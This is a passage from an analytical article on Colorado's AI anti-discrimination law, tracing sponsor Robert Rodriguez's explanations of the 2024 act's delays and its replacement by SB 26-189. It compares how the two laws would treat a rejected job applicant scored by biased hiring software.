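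This is a reasonable way to regulate a changing technology, since a duty to check for discrimination does not depend on how a program works. It is less helpful to companies deciding where to invest, because they cannot yet tell what the finished rules will require. The American Financial Services Association and 15 other groups argued in a letter, *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), that the attorney general's broad power to write rules added to the uncertainty. Rodriguez gave companies another reason to worry when he said on the podcast that he hoped the law would eventually "incorporate more liability".

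The adjustments he promised also depended on a process that was never completed. Attorney General Phil Weiser put off writing the 2024 law's rules while legislators looked for a replacement. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, said the law had moved quickly and, unlike the Colorado Privacy Act, would have benefited from more reflection and feedback. That contrast weakens Rodriguez's favourite precedent. According to the industry letter, the process was so rushed that Colorado companies had to watch Connecticut's amendments to guess what would appear in their own bill a week or two later.

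His argument about trust has some support in the industry. Beth Rudden, who runs the conversational software company Bast AI, testified for the bill in 2024, saying this kind of oversight was needed to build trust in AI, Westword reported. In the joint release published by Manny for Colorado after the bill became law, Rodriguez said that responsible innovation and consumer protection "can go hand in hand". A law could well help a careful vendor persuade a nervous hospital or bank to buy its product.

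A job applicant usually cannot refuse to be scored by an employer's software, so public distrust may do little to slow the software's spread. A March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited in the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026), found that more people were using AI even as concern about it grew, and 55 per cent thought it did more harm than good. The poll strengthens Rodriguez's case for protecting people but gives little support to the idea that a technology needs trust to spread.

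His best answer is about liability. He said on the podcast that he had tried not to stifle innovation, and he pointed to the law's defences for companies that find and fix errors and to its lack of a private right of action. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a startup did not have to fear a class action under it. Bedayn reported that AI companies had asked for that limit and generally got it.

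He sometimes overstated the protection. While promoting his 2025 revision, he told Colorado Politics that for companies acting in good faith "there is no 'come after you'". A legal defence helps a company win a case, but it does not stop the attorney general from opening one, and the company needs records to prove the defence. People could still sue under existing discrimination law. David Stauss, the privacy lawyer on the podcast, said some companies write two risk assessments, one for outsiders and one kept confidential under attorney-client privilege. This is a sensible precaution, but also the kind of legal expense Nordmark had predicted.

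### Small firms and the medical-equipment photographer

By the time of the podcast, Rodriguez had accepted several of the critics' points. He said the sponsors had consulted the technology industry "pretty aggressively" but "didn't probably do the work that we needed" with small startups. He doubted that a "small mom and pop" business could do many risk assessments. In May 2026 he said startups would struggle with assessments more than large AI companies would, and he agreed to leave assessments out of the replacement law, although he had wanted to keep them. He told Axios that the new bill protected consumers "while not being onerous on developers" (*Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules*, 2026).

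He also wanted to clarify how the 2024 law treated fraud detection, because he had not meant to stop banks from looking for fraud. The law already excluded anti-fraud technology that did not use facial recognition, unless it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A bank that refused a loan because its software suspected fraud could therefore have lost the exclusion.

Rodriguez blamed some of the alarm on lawyers, who he said had wrongly told many people that the law applied to them. He gave the example of a task force member who photographed medical equipment for a website. The photographer's lawyer had said the law covered the business because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez recalled the answer: "No, because you're not discriminating."

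He was probably right about the photographer, but for the wrong reason. The photographer was outside the high-risk rules because a picture of a scanner does not decide whether anyone gets health care. Treating people fairly did not exempt a company, since an employer with perfectly unbiased hiring software still had to assess it. Vivek Krishnamurthy, another law professor on the task force, correctly explained the test to The Colorado Sun in 2025, saying that an AI system had to be a substantial factor in a consequential decision in one of eight areas. He said photo-editing software and spell checkers were not covered. He slightly overstated the point when he said the law did not apply at all outside those areas, because a chatbot on the photographer's website might still have needed a notice that it was AI.

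The Colorado Technology Association was right that the definition of AI was broad, but wrong to suggest that ordinary software would generally face the law's heavier duties. Still, the law's scope did confuse people, and not only cautious lawyers. Young and colleagues listed dynamic prices on shopping sites as covered, although shopping is not one of the eight areas. They also listed sentencing recommendations, although legislators had removed criminal justice from the bill. A small business could easily have paid for legal advice only to learn that it didn't have to do anything.

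### Was the law too weak?

Labour and consumer groups complained that the bill was too weak. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labour federation, opposed it at the April 2024 hearing and called self-regulation in the name of innovation "a cloak with a dagger hidden in it". She objected that the bill relied on companies to report themselves, had definitions too open to enforce, and presumed that developers had taken reasonable care.

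Her federation softened its position after legislators added the right to appeal adverse decisions, an amendment the Colorado Technology Association raised with Polis as a concern. Forseth later described the federation's view as "not happy with it but it's OK, a step forward". She still objected to the exemptions for small employers, since a rejected applicant is no better off when the company that discriminated is small.

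Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, also thought the small-business exemption was too broad. He told The Colorado Sun in May 2024 that the law had "very weak enforcement provisions" and that its protection for trade secrets left companies room for "mischief". That protection partly addressed Kinnebrew's fear that Minerva would lose its competitive advantage if she had to disclose her training data. Scherer still thought the law was about as good as he could have expected, because he traced it back to "model legislation written by an HR tech company".

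He was referring to Workday, which sells software for managing staff. Workday told The Colorado Sun that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states, but not in Colorado. Its head of public policy congratulated Polis on the law, which he said matched the company's vision for regulation. Workday could still have influenced the law indirectly, since Rodriguez took much of his text from Connecticut, but its account does not confirm that it wrote the template. The bill that passed also contained an appeal right that much of the industry disliked.

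Other consumer advocates wanted to strengthen the law rather than scrap it. A December 2024 letter published by Consumer Federation of America (2024) called it "a welcome step" but said Colorado's consumers and workers needed more. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's AI ethics team, wanted accredited independent organisations to test algorithms for bias, Bedayn reported. Such testing would have addressed Forseth's objection to self-reporting, but it would probably have cost startups more.

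Rodriguez treated criticism from both sides as a good sign, saying at the Pluribus News event that a bill is sometimes in a good place when "both sides are feeling a bit of pain". But the two criticisms can both be valid, because a law can burden small companies with paperwork and still do too little for the people their software turns down.

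## How has he explained the law's delay and replacement?

Rodriguez gave a different explanation for each setback to the Colorado AI Act. In June 2024 he accepted that the act might have unintended consequences for business. In May 2025 he said neither side liked his attempt to fix it, and in August he blamed the largest technology companies. By May 2026 he was blaming money and a change in federal policy.

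### The June 2024 letter

Soon after Polis signed the law, about 200 technology executives and investors wrote to him to complain. One of them, Dan Caruso, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that he had heard of the bill only after it became law. He thought it could impose reporting duties on a grocery store that used AI at the checkout. That was probably wrong, since adding up someone's shopping is not a consequential decision.

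On 13 June 2024, four weeks after the signing, Rodriguez, Polis and Weiser published an open letter promising to revise the law before it took effect. They said they would narrow the definition of AI to the riskiest systems and put the main burden on developers rather than on smaller companies that use other firms' software. The attorney general would investigate after the fact, and companies would have to disclose less in advance. Consumers would appeal to the attorney general instead of the company.

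This was a big retreat for a sponsor whose law relied on companies acting before anyone complained. The three men also agreed that a patchwork of state rules would hurt the technology sector, an argument Rodriguez later played down on the Regulatory Oversight podcast.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that they had proposed the changes before the official task force, which included labour and consumer groups, had met. He said the changes would "completely neuter the law". Rodriguez did not respond to the Sun's request for comment. The letter may reflect Polis's views more than Rodriguez's, because Polis had doubts about the law from the start.

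### SB 25-318

Rodriguez spent much of the next legislative session in talks with technology companies, civil rights groups and chambers of commerce, at first twice a week and later three times a week. He introduced SB 25-318 on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. He told Colorado Politics that his draft covered 90 per cent of what the governor had sought. The two sides could not agree on the rest, so he made "an executive decision".

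The bill would have postponed the most demanding duties until 2027, added exemptions for small businesses, narrowed the right to appeal and ended the duty to report risks to the attorney general. Industry groups still opposed it. According to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* (2025), Ruthie Barko of the industry group TechNet said companies still could not tell when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision. She also thought seven days was too short to fix a violation. The Colorado Bankers Association feared that banks would have to notify customers every time they blocked a payment for suspected fraud.

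Schools and universities complained that the negotiators had left them out. Rodriguez said they had never brought him their concerns. He also said the technology side wanted to exempt deployers and drop employment from the law, which he refused. He called some of those seeking outright repeal "agents of chaos".

By the hearing on 5 May, he had given up on the rewrite and planned only to move the start date from February to April 2026. He asked Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, whether his bill was an improvement. She replied that if her board had thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill. Rodriguez then asked the committee to shelve the bill, and the committee voted 5 to 2 to do so.

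Rodriguez explained the failure by saying that "both sides were not happy with the bill" (The Colorado Sun, 2025) and that a previously unregulated industry had fought it. Seth Sternberg, a technology executive who served on the task force, blamed the bill, calling it "a last minute, poorly executed patch". Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO said her side had given industry 90 per cent of what it wanted, but technology companies could not agree among themselves.

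Nobody has published a count behind either 90 per cent figure. Rodriguez was partly responsible for the bill's late introduction. He told the committee he had realised a couple of weeks earlier that there was no consensus, and he introduced the bill anyway, hoping for a breakthrough.

Polis and Weiser, who signed the 2024 letter with him, wanted a much longer delay than he did. On the day the bill died, they and four other Democrats asked the legislature to postpone the law until January 2027. Republican Senator Mark Baisley had proposed the same date in committee, but the Democrats there voted it down. A year later, the legislature chose January 2027 for the replacement law to take effect.

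### The August 2025 special session

Polis called a special session for August 2025, mainly to close a budget gap, and added AI to the agenda. Rodriguez told Axios that the subject would be "distracting" and too "messy" for a short session. He had come to believe that opponents who asked for changes wanted "to kill my policy". Polis said it was better to act soon because the law's start date was approaching.

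The AFL-CIO and the ACLU of Colorado supported Rodriguez's new bill, SB 4. A rival House bill, backed by a coalition of technology companies and the shopping app Ibotta, would have relied on existing civil rights and consumer protection laws. The House bill's sponsors gutted it on the session's second day, The Colorado Sun reported.

On the evening of 24 August, legislators and lobbyists described a tentative deal, but Rodriguez told reporters, "There's no deal yet." Representatives of the largest technology companies said the negotiators had cut them out, according to KUNC's *Democrats are finalizing deal on tweaks* (2025).

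Late that night Rodriguez introduced an amendment to make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable. Under such a rule, someone who wins a discrimination case can generally collect the full damages from either company, which then has to recover the other's share. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* (2025) reported that the amendment would also have removed the original bill's protections for companies. By Monday morning the deal was falling apart.

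Rodriguez told the Senate that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had come together, "but big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability", KUNC reported. Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the bill with him, also blamed the technology companies. She took her name off the bill in protest when he changed it to only delay the law. Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said the liability rule would have raised legal risks for all businesses and that no other state had one like it.

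In each account, the deal collapsed over liability. The accounts do not support Rodriguez's claim that business was on board and only the technology giants objected. The chamber represents many ordinary employers, who had their own reason to worry because a company that bought faulty hiring software could have been held liable for the developer's mistake.

News reports give two different Senate votes on the delay, and both are correct. The Colorado Senate's *2025 Senate Journal* (2025) records that senators passed the bill 32 to 2 on 25 August. The House then amended it, so the Senate voted again the next day and passed it 29 to 3. The House vote was 48 to 14, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Polis signed the bill on 28 August, moving the law's start date to 30 June 2026.

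### The working group and SB 26-189

Polis next set up a working group of technology, business, labour and consumer representatives, as the Colorado Chamber had recommended. Axios' *Colorado's new AI bill wins support from key players* reported that the group met for six months, went through 11 drafts and endorsed the final one unanimously. The group did much of this work in private.

The group published its draft in March 2026, and Rodriguez introduced a nearly identical bill on 1 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed the bill 13 days after Rodriguez introduced it.

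According to Woodruff (2026), in *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, the draft included a right to cure, which gave companies up to 90 days to fix an alleged violation. Rodriguez made one important change to the draft, cutting this period to 60 days and having the right expire in 2030. He compared the original version to a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and argued that companies should know by then whether they were giving people a disclosure.

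He regretted the loss of required testing, telling the committee that the bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements" and that people would only be told that an automated decision had been made. He was right that the bill doesn't require testing, but it does contain other requirements.

### One rejected applicant under both laws

Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job. The employer's software gives her a low score, and the employer turns her down. Her file wrongly shows no degree. Neither she nor the employer knows that the software also marks down older applicants.

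The table compares what the 2024 law would have done for her with the terms of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It assumes an employer large enough to owe all the duties in the 2024 law.

| Stage | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker, beforehand | Takes reasonable care to prevent discrimination; gives the employer documents on data, limits and bias tests | Gives the employer documents on intended uses, known harmful uses, types of training data and known limits |
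| Employer, beforehand | Takes reasonable care; runs a risk programme; completes a yearly impact assessment | No risk programme or assessment |
| Before the decision | Tells her that AI will play a part | Tells her the same, if only through a prominent notice or link |
| After the rejection | Gives the main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, describes the decision and the software's role; on request, names the software and the types and sources of data |
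| Correction | Wrong personal data | Wrong personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Review | Appeal, to a human where technically feasible | Human review on request, where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; a defence for companies that find and fix violations | Attorney general only; until 2030, companies first get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed |

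She could correct the missing degree under either law. The 2026 law also defines a proper review more exactly. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not simply defer to the software.

Correcting her data would not remove the age bias. The tests and assessments in the 2024 law might have exposed it before she applied, but the 2026 law does not require anyone to look for it, and she has no right to correct the score.

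She may not learn why she scored badly either, although Rodriguez believes people deserve to know the criteria. The new law requires that the human reviewer have access to the main factors behind the software's output, but it does not expressly require the employer to disclose them to her.

The right to cure may not help her much. An employer that forgot to tell her about the software could avoid a penalty by sending the notice within the 60 days, but it may have filled the job by then.

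Rodriguez hopes liability will make up for the lost testing. In his Colorado Chamber podcast interview, reported by TSS Colorado, he said liability would give companies an incentive to make sure their products did no harm before selling them. SB 26-189 does not let the bookkeeper sue under the act itself. If she sues under existing discrimination law, the act divides fault between developer and employer, partly according to how the developer intended the software to be used. This division of fault replaced the joint and several liability that had caused the 2025 deal to fail.

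The threat of a lawsuit could well make developers more careful. But the bookkeeper would first have to suspect that her age was the reason, then prove it without the assessment that the 2024 law would have required. If she knew that software played a part and who made it, her lawyer would at least have somewhere to start.

### "Massive amounts of money"

At the bill's first hearing on 5 May 2026, Rodriguez said the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending to influence AI policy. He joked that the money could have paid for a new wing on the Capitol.

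Published figures show heavy lobbying, but not how much anyone spent on AI. Axios' *Capitol Pulse* (2024) reported that clients paid Colorado lobbyists a record $69.6 million in the 2023–24 fiscal year. That sum covers every subject, and the year ended before the 2025 disputes over the law. For the six-day special session, Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* cites an Axios Denver count of more than 100 companies and organisations that hired about 150 lobbyists to shape Rodriguez's bill. Some, including Amazon, hired several.

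Others at the Capitol shared his view. During the special session, Senator Julie Gonzales, a Democrat, complained of the "stunning brunt of AI leverage". Before the session, consumer and labour groups had accused technology and venture capital firms of having "moved the goalposts" in negotiations, according to IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* (2025).

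Money probably gave industry more influence and helped it keep up the pressure for two years. But it is not the whole explanation, because Polis had reservations before the main lobbying campaign began, and schools and universities had their own objections. Rodriguez himself had signed a letter in 2024 accepting many of the critics' points.

### Federal pressure and unhappy sides

As a second reason for the narrower bill, Rodriguez told the committee that the Trump administration had "decided to go a different direction on regulating AI". But in the podcast interview, released the day before, he said he did not structure the bill to meet federal concerns.

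The dates support him on the xAI lawsuit. The working group published its draft in March and xAI sued in April, so the group could not have written the draft in response. But President Trump's executive order against state AI laws came three months before the draft. Axios reported that the bill's sponsors also said repealing the 2024 law would make the lawsuit moot, so they had the case in mind by May. Rodriguez may have meant that federal hostility had weakened his bargaining position, not that he had drafted the bill to satisfy the Justice Department, in which case his two remarks could both be true.

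His comments about discontent with a bill are harder to reconcile. In 2024 he thought a bill could be in a good place when both sides felt some pain. In 2026 he told the podcast, "sometimes when not everybody's happy, you're in a good place". But in 2025 he cited both sides' unhappiness to explain why SB 25-318 failed.

Discontent alone is therefore weak evidence of a bill's quality. Industry groups disliked SB 25-318 enough to oppose it, while in 2026 most of the main groups accepted a bill that none of them loved. Rodriguez's remark after the final vote, "Everybody lost and everybody won," came closer to this distinction.

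### How others judged the new law

The ACLU and the Colorado Chamber both supported SB 26-189 at its first hearing. Anaya Robinson, the ACLU's public policy director, called it "an important step" towards helping people understand how these systems affect decisions about their lives. Furman said it balanced the interests of businesses and consumers while protecting the state's competitiveness. Some other technology and consumer advocates still had concerns, and wanted either lighter enforcement for developers or more protection for the public.

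Forseth spoke for a coalition of labour and consumer groups in KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). She called the law "a good first step" and welcomed "a path to hold developers accountable" for discrimination. She had judged the 2024 law much the same way, although it required far more of companies. Labour groups may have expected less after two years of fighting over repeal and delay.

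Javier Mabrey, a Democratic state representative, was the most critical of those who voted for the bill. He said it did "nowhere near enough" to protect people from "black boxes" that decide who gets a job or a home, but he thought some regulation was better than none. He promised to make the legislature debate the law again, and he wants individuals to be able to sue. A right to sue would help someone like the bookkeeper if her employer ignored the law and the attorney general did not take up her case.

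At the signing on 14 May, Rodriguez called his earlier approach "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). These are his most recent remarks on the law that are easy to find.

### The attorney general's rules

Much now depends on rules that Weiser must adopt by 1 January 2027. His office took early comments until 13 July 2026 and filed draft rules on 11 August, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026). The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October.

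Byte Back reports that the draft proposes detailed standards for when software "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the law applies to the bookkeeper. The draft also sets out what an employer must tell someone after an adverse decision and what counts as meaningful human review. The final wording could give her a more useful explanation than the statute alone guarantees.

By early December 2026, Weiser had less than four weeks left to meet the deadline, and the court order in the xAI case still barred him from enforcing the law.
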